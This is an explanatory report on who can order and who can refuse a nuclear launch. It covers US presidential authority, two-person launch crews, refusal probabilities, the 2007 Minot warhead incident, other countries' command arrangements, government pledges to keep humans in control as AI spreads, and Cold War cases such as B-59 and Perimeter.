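If the military wakes the president to report an attack, others have already judged it to be real, at least provisionally, and have chosen which options to present. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said of the launch system, "It's not designed to debate the decision." Reagan, who expected to have six minutes to decide, asked in his memoir, "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?"

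The president can't recheck the sensors in the time available. Officers also have little reason to resist an order to retaliate. US policy reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" involving vital interests, and an incoming attack almost certainly qualifies.

Authorization here mostly adds the chance of a refusal, along with a choice among strikes. That chance has some value because the president may know things that a warning crew does not, such as what the other country's leader said on the telephone that morning. But a president needs a reason to doubt the warning, and most such reasons would have to come from the people who have just vouched for it.

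### When the president starts the conversation

An unprompted order gives officers much more to question, and more time to do so because no missiles are incoming. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that, as head of Strategic Command, he would first have called his own operations center to ask, "Why am I being awakened by the president asking about nuclear weapons?" He would then have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital interests were at stake. If not, he would have stopped to find out what was happening. He said the officer who takes the president's call should ask for more information and bring in other advisers rather than refuse outright.

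Service members can refuse later, but only on legal grounds. In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, Kehler (2017) told senators that service members must follow legal orders from a proper authority and are "equally bound to question (and ultimately refuse) illegal orders". The law of war requires that a strike serve a military need, distinguish military targets from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose. Kehler also cited a US policy of not considering nuclear use against countries that have no nuclear weapons and keep their nonproliferation commitments.

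Very few people are in a position to refuse a launch order. A missile crew underground does not know why the order came and has to presume that it is legal, so the decision to refuse would fall to senior officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command. They would have to judge the order without a court ruling, and disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime.

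War also weakens the legal check. Weaver, the former Joint Chiefs planner, gave the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans, which he considered proportionate. The president would have to show that the strike would save them, not just assert it. Weaver was not very worried about a president who suddenly went mad in peacetime, but he worried that "you don't have much protection against" one who is erratic in a war.

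AI could weaken the officers' check without changing the president's authority. If the system that had alarmed the president also supplied the displays in Kehler's operations center, Kehler would only get the same assessment from his first call. A figure like Weaver's 170 million could also come from a model that nobody on the call had time to examine.

*Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif, 2017) reports that the November 2017 hearing was the first on launch authority by a congressional committee since 1976, and that all three witnesses urged caution about changing the rules. Kehler warned that conflicting signals could confuse or paralyze the forces at a critical moment. But Senator Ed Markey said the country should not be trusting the generals "to be a check on the President".

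### Schlesinger in 1974, Milley in 2021

Senior officials have twice tried to add their own check on a president's launch order. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's erratic behavior, told military officials to get approval from him or Kissinger if Nixon gave them a launch order. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order.

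People who see these steps as safeguards can point out that the steps add a second person to a system that requires only one. Milley told Congress that the chairman is in the chain of communication for nuclear orders, though not in the chain of command, so by his account he was reminding officers of an existing procedure. Others saw a breach of civilian control, and Senator Marco Rubio asked President Biden to fire Milley. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman had made the general objection in 2017, in an article that Knight-Boyle cites. They argued that relying on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and bad for the constitution.

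Schlesinger required approval, which in effect gave him and Kissinger a veto that no law provides. Milley, by Knight-Boyle's account, asked for a telephone call, and consulting the chairman is normal when there is time. The breach is therefore much clearer in the 1974 case.

Neither step was a dependable safeguard. Subordinates would not have had to obey either instruction, and Milley might have had no lawful means of stopping an order once he heard of it. An official with worse judgment than the president's could also use a private instruction to hold up a justified order.

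### Who gives the order in other countries

Other nuclear states publish less. Their laws, doctrines and official statements usually name who decides, but rarely explain how the decision would work in practice.

| Country | Who can order nuclear use | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | How long officers would delay a doubtful order, and whether they would refuse it |
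| Russia | The president, under the published nuclear doctrine | Whether the order also needs the defense minister or the chief of the General Staff, who have briefcases of their own |
| Britain | The prime minister | Whether the military chief who passes on the order could refuse it |
| France | The president | What would happen if the officers who relay the order objected |
| China | By most accounts the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs | Whether Xi needs the agreement of the commission or of other party leaders |
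| India | The Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs | Whether the prime minister could act without the rest of the council |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, a body of ministers and military chiefs that the prime minister chairs | How much the army would decide in practice, and what a strategic commander's post created in 2025 changes |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, under a 2022 law | Whether anyone could question the order |

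On paper, India and Pakistan require several people to discuss a nuclear order before anyone sends it, which the American system does not. But discussion takes time, and the two countries are neighbors, so an incoming missile may leave very little of it. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centers. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile carried a nuclear warhead. No council can meet in that time, so Pakistan would have to wait for the missile to land or rely on the judgment of a duty officer or a machine.

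### What governments have promised about AI

Since 2022, several governments have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons as AI spreads, but these promises cover different parts of the decision chain.

| Commitment | Who made it | What people must control | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Potentially every stage from detection to execution |
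| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | The same, for decisions to start or end nuclear use | The same, plus ending a nuclear war |
| Defence AI strategy, 2022 | Britain | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons | Authorization |
| Blueprint for Action, from a summit on military AI in South Korea, 2024 | About 60 governments, without China or Russia | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Potentially every stage from detection to execution |
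| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Authorization |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Checking the order, and execution |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026, as a US official described it | United States, China | The launch of major military operations | Authorization and perhaps execution, without naming nuclear weapons |

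The word "informing" matters most because it covers the stages before the order. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* quotes it from the 2022 working paper, the US posture review and the 2024 blueprint. The word "critical" is the weak point. Su and colleagues found that no state had fully explained which actions count as critical, so a government could decide that an AI summary of radar tracks is only a convenience and consider its promise kept.

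The American commitments also differ in legal force. A later president can replace the posture review, which is one administration's policy. A later president can also replace the October 2024 national security memo, which, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures. The statute is harder to undo but narrower. It states a policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the need for people to act before a launch. It does not cover attack assessment.

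China agreed to the 2024 statement after months of resistance. Its next commitments were broader and vaguer. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of a September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, which affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account mentioned a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification.

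The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation. But "involved" is a weak word, since it covers an officer who approves a machine's plan without reading it. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

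Russia has joined none of these commitments. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Putin agreed to a joint declaration with Trump and Xi (full text in Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. A wider group might have adopted the "informing and executing" wording at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the conference ended without an agreed document (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

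### A floor, or protection for the safest stage

One view is that the promise is a useful minimum. Governments might want to automate the launch decision, particularly if they had less than a minute of warning or feared that an attack would kill their leader. A public promise makes such a system politically harder to build, and gives officers and engineers something to cite if a superior proposes one. Lonergan suggests judging the US-China arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to become more transparent to each other. By that standard, getting China to state the principle at all was progress.

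The opposing view is that the narrow version of the promise protects the stage governments were least likely to automate anyway, because leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep the power to start a nuclear war. AI is spreading in the earlier stages. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning, which analyze large streams of data, were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on assessments written by AI, or if AI speeds up a crisis so much that people need it to keep up.

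The second view describes the 2024 Biden-Xi wording accurately, since a state could automate everything up to the order and still comply. The promise still has value, since the two views conflict only if governments treat it as sufficient. The 2022 wording already covers the earlier stages, but it needs a list of the actions that count as critical. One entry might require a person to compare the satellite and radar data directly before any assessment reaches a leader.

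Such a list would be harder to verify than a missile count, because inspectors can't see whether an officer checked a summary or merely forwarded it. Governments could still describe their procedures to each other and train crews to follow them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) still called for agreements that would turn the principle into working safeguards.

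## Launch crews and the two-person concept

The Pentagon command center can send the president's order as an Emergency Action Message in about a minute, and crews would receive it within seconds, according to Knight-Boyle. The short message contains codes, a strike plan, and a launch time, but it has no room to explain why the president wants the strike.

Two officers staff each underground Minuteman missile control center. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch sequence at Delta One, a Cold War control center now part of a historic site. An alarm sounded, and a coded message came over the speaker. The officers checked that it was authentic, unlocked a small red safe and took out one key each. They strapped themselves into their chairs, and the deputy repeated the codes as the commander read them out. Then they turned their keys together.

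Today's crews also type in the number of the strike plan, which directs the missiles to their targets. In peacetime the missiles point at the open ocean. The crews then unlock the missiles with codes from the message. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, quotes an officer who compared this step to cocking a pistol. Turning the keys sends the missiles a "launch vote", and votes from two separate crews launch them.

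On a submarine, the captain and the second-in-command open a safe that holds the key for firing the missiles. A launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

### What a crew can check

| Question | Can the crew answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message complete and readable? | Yes | The crew decodes and validates it |
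| Is it authentic? | Yes | The crew compares its codes with a sealed card from the safe |
| Is another missile crew trying to launch without an order? | Yes | The control center receives signs of the launch command, and the crew can block it |
| Is the country really under attack? | No | The message contains no evidence |
| Is the order lawful? | No | The crew does not know the reason for it |
| Is the order wise, or the president sane? | No | The codes would be the same either way |

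The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires both missile officers to authenticate the order before they send any launch command. Commanders can depart from many of the safety rules in an emergency, but nobody may fire a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, even in wartime. The Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) contained nearly the same requirements.

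Under these rules, the crew never has to judge whether the order makes sense, so a crew that followed every rule would launch on an order based on a false alarm. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) likewise tells engineers to treat targeting data from national command channels as "valid upon receipt".

### Why there are always two people

Under the two-person concept, nobody may have access to a nuclear weapon, or be able to fire one, without a second qualified person. It is meant to prevent unauthorized use by someone disturbed, disloyal or careless. Both people must have passed a reliability screening program, know the safety rules for the task, and be able to promptly recognize a mistake or a forbidden act.

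The two-person rule shapes many details of a crew's shift. One officer may sleep on duty, but both must be awake whenever the safe with the authentication cards is unlocked. Both inspect the seals on the launch equipment at every crew change. No one person or courier team may have all the code information needed to launch a weapon. In the old control centers, the two key switches were 12 feet apart. Wiese writes that the crew now has to turn a key and three other switches at the same moment, which one person cannot do alone.

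The Air Force now makes a weaker claim about what the rule achieves. The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* quotes a 2013 version that was meant to ensure a lone person "cannot" commit an unauthorized act. The 2020 version aims to "minimize and detect" opportunities for one. The newer wording is probably more accurate. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), Blair, the former launch officer, had worked out during his service how to launch the missiles under his control (200 in one place in the article, 150 in another) without authorization.

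The concept protects against everyone in the chain except the president, who needs no second person to give a valid order.

### Five crews and two votes

Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews, and votes from any two are enough to launch. To stop a prompt launch, at least four crews must refuse. Both officers in a crew have to turn their keys for it to vote, so four officers in four different crews could prevent one, but six officers making up three whole crews could not.

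Suppose each of the five crews refuses independently with probability p. The chance that four particular crews refuse and the fifth votes is p⁴(1 − p). Any of the five could be the one that votes, so the chance of exactly four refusals is 5p⁴(1 − p). Adding the chance that all five refuse, the chance of at least four refusals is 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Chance that each crew refuses | Chance that refusals stop the squadron | Same, if an aircraft adds one vote |
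|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 75% | 63% | 24% |

The last column accounts for a launch-control aircraft, which can also vote. If it does, blocking a launch would require all five crews to refuse. Wiese adds that the aircraft could launch the missiles by itself if something had compromised every crew on the ground. But the ground crews normally keep it locked out, and the published rules do not show how quickly it could take over from crews who refused.

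Even if each launch crew had a 50% chance of refusing, a squadron's launch would probably go ahead. The chance of stopping it would reach 50% only at a refusal rate of about 69%. Stopping one squadron would also leave the rest of the force able to launch. The roughly 400 US silo missiles would fill eight squadrons, and if crews refused independently at a 50% rate, the chance of stopping all eight would be about 1 in 650,000.

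Crews that refuse a launch order might have to actively block the launch. If only one crew votes to launch, a timer delays the launch for at least 30 minutes so that other crews can notice the vote and block it. This implies that a single vote would eventually launch the missiles if nobody intervened. To prevent that, a refusing crew would have to send the inhibit command, which is meant for stopping unauthorized launches. A single crew could not stop the rest of the squadron this way, because several crews together can override its attempt to block an authorized launch.

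Refusals are more likely to stop a launch from a submarine than from a missile squadron, at least in theory. If all four officers have to take part and nobody can replace them, one refusal stops the launch. If each officer has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that the launch is stopped is about 34%, compared with 0.05% for the missile squadron. But a captain could perhaps replace an officer who refused, and the four would be working under the captain's command aboard the same vessel.

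### Why crews would not decide independently

All these figures treat the crews' decisions as statistically independent, which they probably are not. The crews get the same message at the same time, after the same training and screening. They would also know whether commanders had recently raised the alert level.

Crews are much more likely to stop a launch if they share a reason to refuse. Suppose all the crews obey 90% of the time and all refuse the other 10% of the time. The chance of a stop is then 10%, about 200 times higher than if each crew independently refused 10% of the time. An order that arrived with no crisis in the news might give every crew the same doubt.

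During a crisis, the influences that crews share would mostly favor obedience, since a high alert would lead them to expect a launch order. The chance that crews would stop a launch could be close to zero when a mistaken launch is most likely.

### Six warheads over the United States, 2007

Nuclear safeguards can fail together, and the clearest evidence comes from the handling of bomber weapons. On August 30, 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that no one involved knew were aboard.

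The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. A bomber was to carry two racks of six missiles, one under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that staff at Minot replaced one of the racks in the movement plan with another but did not update the documents that crews used for daily work. Crews therefore collected the original rack, whose missiles still had their warheads.

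The crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the racks, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew each had to verify what was inside the missiles, but none did so properly. Raaberg (2007) found in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* that the B-52's navigator spot-checked only one missile, which was on the rack without warheads. DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* reports that Minot's control center also failed to check the racks' status in a database.

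The bomber sat at Barksdale for nine hours after the flight before a crew came to unload it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. That crew followed procedure and found the warheads. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force failure to maintain nuclear weapons accountability* quotes a newspaper report that the mistake went unnoticed for 36 hours in all.

If each of the four groups had independently missed the warheads one time in ten, all four would have missed them only once in 10,000 cases. But they all had the same wrong schedule, and each could assume that an earlier group had looked. Raaberg concluded that the staff who wrote the schedule "trusted each other, but never verified the information they received".

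Shortcuts had also become normal. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had begun hooking up the trailer before finishing it. Missiles with and without warheads look identical from outside. Minot had once marked those without warheads with signs and orange cones, but had gradually switched to a sheet of paper. Some crews did not think "verify" meant looking inside.

Raaberg found that the flight crew at Minot could not have armed or launched the missiles and that nobody had compromised the codes. The technical barriers still worked, and the incident was not close to an unauthorized launch. It is more useful as a warning about relying on people to check one another. A launch crew with a valid order is in a similar position to the navigator, because many people earlier in the chain should already have checked everything.

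### How the Air Force chooses and trains crews

A crew's willingness to launch depends partly on whom the Air Force selects. The Air Force's reliability program removes people who might launch without an order. Wiese notes that it also removes people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

Training then makes launching routine. The University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) describes 25 to 30 sessions in a simulator at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, with tasks ranging from reporting a fault at one silo to launching a squadron's missiles. Crews keep training every month after they qualify. A federal judge noted in the U.S. Claims Court's *19 Cl. Ct. 33* (1989) that only the release and enabling codes distinguish a real launch from practice.

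Strategic Command measures the result as a probability. The Nautilus Institute quotes a 2020 instruction that defines it as the chance that crews will receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed". By that measure, a crew that refuses for reasons of conscience counts as a failure, just as a crew with a broken receiver does.

The program has not always produced careful crews. In July 2008, three members of a missile crew at Minot fell asleep while in possession of launch code devices, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force later suspended more than 90 launch officers for cheating on exams, according to Truthout's *A New Examination for Missile Launch Officers and the Rest of Us*.

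### Harold Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, a Vietnam veteran, was training at Vandenberg to be a launch officer. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed that some system of checks prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

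The Air Force took Hering out of the class. He told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, and that he needed to know how to recognize one. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". Hering said in an interview that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board recommended his discharge, and after two years of appeals he left the service and became a truck driver. In 1974, while Hering's case was still open, Defense Secretary Schlesinger grew so worried about President Nixon's state of mind that he told officers to check any launch order with him or Kissinger.

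Hering's case was not unique. Captain Larry Tilley, who had an outstanding record, entered missile training without volunteering and said in January 1981 that he had a moral objection to using nuclear weapons offensively. After learning in a briefing that an unprovoked first strike would be against US policy, he said he could turn the key. The Air Force disqualified him anyway and then discharged him.

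The judge ruled the discharge arbitrary because Air Force rules required Tilley to report his doubts and forbade punishing him for them. An Air Force official had defended the discharge by noting that the service had separated 49 missile officers for moral reasons in fiscal years 1979 to 1985. The judge warned that officers who expected punishment would keep their doubts to themselves. If he was right, discharging officers who reported doubts made crews look more willing to launch than they were, and nobody can know what value of p to use in the squadron calculation.

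### Obedience and deterrence

However, the judge sided with the Air Force on who should serve in missile crews, reasoning that it had to be free to exclude Tilley because the work left no room for "any wavering or hesitation". The usual argument for obedience is that deterrence works only if an enemy expects retaliation, and an enemy who thought that crews would debate their orders might be tempted to attack. A crew that refused an order could also be overruling an elected president with much less information.

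The squadron figures suggest that deterrence can tolerate some hesitation. If one crew in four refused, the squadron would still launch promptly more than 98% of the time, and no enemy would attack in the hope that it wouldn't. The argument for strict obedience is stronger after an attack. If only two of the five control centers survived, a 10% refusal rate would block or delay the launch 19% of the time.

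Critics object that the system trains people to kill millions without asking why. In the Slate article, Ron Rosenbaum argues that nobody should turn a launch key in any circumstances. Moshe Halbertal, an Israeli military ethicist he interviewed, also considers nuclear retaliation morally unacceptable. On this view there is no reason to want dependable crews, but people who think retaliation is sometimes justified have to ask whether refusals would prevent the wrong launches in particular.

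A launch crew usually cannot tell whether an order is based on a real attack or a false alarm, so its refusals would stop justified and mistaken launches at about the same rate. The exception is an order that makes no sense given what the crew already knows, such as one that arrives during a calm week. Refusal by senior officers is a more selective safeguard because they have a duty to reject illegal orders and can ask questions.

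Replacing the crews with software would therefore remove little judgment about whether an attack was real, since a program can compare codes as well as a person can. But it would remove the small chance that many crews would balk at an absurd order, as well as the people who now watch one another for unauthorized acts. A fault or intrusion in shared software could also affect every control center at once.

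Hering wanted to know whether anyone had checked a launch order before it reached him; he did not ask to judge each order himself. The Air Force could tell its crews who reviews an order, and what those people can refuse, without making any crew less willing to launch. In 1973, the honest answer was that no one had the authority to stop the president.

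## When the leader cannot be reached

Launch crews wait for an order from a leader who is alive and in contact with the forces. An attack on the capital could kill the leader or cut communications before any order went out. An enemy might even strike the leadership first, hoping to prevent retaliation. Strategists call this decapitation.

Governments have dealt with this by settling part of the question in advance and leaving the rest to someone on the spot.

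| Arrangement | Settled in advance | Left to people on the spot | What those people would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's letters of last resort | The prime minister chooses whether to retaliate | A submarine commander judges whether the British state still functions | What the submarine can or cannot hear by radio |
| US predelegation, from the 1950s | The president defined the attacks that commanders could answer | Commanders judged whether an attack qualified and whether they could reach the president | Local radar, reports and the state of the telephone lines |
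| Soviet submarine B-59, October 1962 | Accounts of the rules conflict | The captain and those around him judged whether war had begun | Explosions, and no word from Moscow |
| Soviet Perimeter system | Designers set the conditions, and someone had to switch the system on | A few officers in a bunker sent the launch order | Signals that nuclear weapons had exploded and that contact with leaders had failed |

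### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain keeps at least one missile submarine hidden at sea at all times. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each missile submarine. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy all four unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Most of what the public knows about the letters comes from the historian Peter Hennessy, who interviewed former prime ministers and naval officers.

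Prime ministers reportedly choose among four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, or put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States. Nobody outside the office knows what any of them chose. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, told Hennessy that he would have used the weapons if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself if he had survived.

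Before opening the letter, a commander has to establish that Britain no longer has a working government. The full list of checks is secret. One of them, according to Hennessy, is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

The arrangement splits the decision between two people with incomplete information. The prime minister has time to think and take advice, but has to choose without knowing who will attack, how many people will die or whether retaliation would still serve any purpose. The commander knows that something terrible has probably happened, but may not know much more. Radio silence could also come from a fault in the submarine's receiver or an attack on transmitters alone. The main protection against misreading the silence is that the commander of a hidden submarine can keep listening for days.

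Because the letters are secret, an enemy has to reckon with the chance of retaliation whatever the prime minister wrote. A prime minister can therefore privately decide against retaliating without making an attack more likely, and the instruction matters only if deterrence has already failed.

British crews can reportedly fire their missiles without a code from outside the submarine. The letters depend on this, because a destroyed government could not send a code. Without such a lock, Britain relies on discipline and the need for several people to act together to prevent an unauthorized launch. A commander could therefore disobey the letter, either by firing with the crew's help when told not to retaliate or by declining to fire when told to, and there might be no British authority left to object.

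American submarine crews had a similar technical ability for most of the Cold War. According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon did not completely remove that ability until 1997, when it finished fitting coded control devices to all its submarine missiles.

### Predelegation under Eisenhower

The United States once gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, a practice known as predelegation. President Truman had resisted this, telling his defense secretary in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop an atomic bomb.

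President Dwight Eisenhower worried that an order might come too late. In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a president's order to the forces. At a meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack, and suggested that the commander would use every weapon at hand. That April he authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. In 1959 he approved broader instructions, which let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time or no way to consult the president.

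Those two conditions require different judgments. A commander can test whether the line to Washington is dead by trying it. Whether there is time to wait for an answer is a matter of opinion, and the commander deciding would have forces in danger. Eisenhower seems to have understood the risk. Knight-Boyle describes him as reviewing the drafts closely and wanting to limit the commanders' freedom.

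McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in a January 1961 memo, days after taking office, that under the existing instructions a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place.

A related set of orders, codenamed Furtherance, covered the death or disappearance of the president during an attack. From 1957 to 1968 they called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, without requiring commanders to establish that China had taken part. China did not test a nuclear weapon until 1964. Of the American arrangements on record, this one left the least to human judgment in the crisis, although it needed no computer. Officials had chosen the targets and scale years earlier, leaving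 only the question of whether the president was dead or missing.

In October 1968, every adviser who met President Johnson to discuss Furtherance recommended changing it. Johnson agreed to remove some of the automatic elements and told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only. Later presidents withdrew more of the advance authority. The last known piece apparently ended in 1992. It let the head of NORAD use low-yield weapons to defend US or Canadian territory after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders had failed.

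Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the reversal came from a gradual recognition that the risks outweighed the benefits. The benefits had also shrunk, because by the 1960s the United States had better warning, better communications and missiles that could be launched quickly, so a president could expect to give the order in person. Today, if the president dies, authority passes with the office to the vice president and then down the legal line of succession. Details of the old predelegation rules, and of what replaced them, remain largely classified.

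### What happened aboard B-59

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US bombers were at DEFCON 2 and American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. It was one of four diesel submarines that had left northern Russia on October 1, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The Americans did not know about the torpedo and dropped practice depth charges to signal the submarine to surface.

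In the popular account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided to fire the nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov alone prevented a nuclear war by refusing his consent. The National Interest's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Could Have Ended Very Differently* (2018) explains that normally only the captain and the political officer had to agree. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard.

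The story comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit and spoke to the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi. Orlov described hours of explosions, temperatures above 122 degrees Fahrenheit and sailors losing consciousness. After one especially strong blast, he said, Savitsky ordered an officer to arm the nuclear torpedo and shouted that a war might already be raging above them. In the National Security Archive's translation of his account, Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath" and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, but Orlov did not describe a veto.

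Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, placed the dangerous moment later. He told the National Security Archive in 2012 that B-59 had already surfaced, with its batteries exhausted, when American aircraft and searchlights surprised Savitsky on the conning tower. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. In this account, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

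Arkhipov gave his only known public account at a Moscow conference in 1997, after Savitsky had died. He described planes 20 to 30 meters above the tower and more than 300 cannon shells fired past the submarine. He said the captain could have ordered a dive without thinking, and nobody would then have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it. Arkhipov presented this as a hypothetical and left out his own part, saying only that "it became clear" within minutes that they were not under attack.

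The National Security Archive interprets the speech as implicit confirmation that Savitsky nearly used the weapon. That seems reasonable, because Arkhipov had good reason to deny Mozgovoi's story outright. He was angry about it and regarded it as part of a plot to discredit the Soviet military. The evidence is still thin. None of the other men who described the incident, including Orlov and Ketov, witnessed the exchange on the tower. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention it, and they kept it quiet for almost 40 years. According to an earlier National Security Archive account, the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

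It is also unclear whose permission the captain needed. According to Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, Mozgovoi wrote that only a direct order from the Soviet defense minister could authorize a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov's speech implied that a captain at war could use his weapons. These accounts could both be true if the minister's permission was required only in peacetime. The captain's authority would then have depended on whether war had begun, and a hunted submarine could rarely come up to ask Moscow.

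At most, the accounts show that Savitsky probably called for the torpedo in panic or rage and that Arkhipov helped change his mind. They do not establish that Arkhipov won a formal vote by refusing. If Ketov was right, Arkhipov's advantage was that he stayed on the tower a few seconds longer and could see what the lights were for.

The danger went beyond one captain's temper. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once during the crisis. Orlov thought an accident was the greater danger, given the condition of the men and machines on board.

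### Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand"

By the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them and cripple the command network before they gave an order. Their engineers built a backup called Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand. In popular accounts, it is a computer that would destroy the United States by itself if Moscow fell.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a Soviet system that needed people both to activate it and to order a launch. Once activated, it monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether its link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, launch authority passed to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. According to the National Security Archive, a few people there could then launch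 command rockets, which would transmit launch orders in flight to missiles in their silos.

So Perimeter was semiautomatic, at least in this version. On the ten-level scale of automation, the assessment would rate close to 10 and the final step about 5, since nothing would happen unless the officers acted. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on the system, said the military considered and rejected a fully automatic design.

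It is harder to say how much of a safeguard the officers' consent would have been. From deep underground, they could not have seen who had attacked or why, and the system was built for a moment when nobody could tell them. A single nuclear explosion near a command center, whether from a small attack or an accident, could also meet both of the system's conditions by triggering the sensors and cutting the link. Blair, the former US launch officer, was uneasy that the system left launch orders to a few people "with so much automation".

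Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard against haste. Leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and they died. Without it, they would have had to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles landed. This is a serious argument, similar to the case for hidden submarines, but it depends on leaders trusting the system enough to wait and on the system not falsely detecting their deaths.

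No declassified Russian document establishes how Perimeter worked, whether anyone ever activated it in a crisis, or how much freedom the officers had. The National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that the system may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, and Schwartz and Horowitz write that it may still be active in some form. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty. Medvedev referred to the Dead Hand in the remarks that led President Trump to announce submarine movements in 2025. Karakaev and Medvedev both had an interest in foreigners believing in the system.

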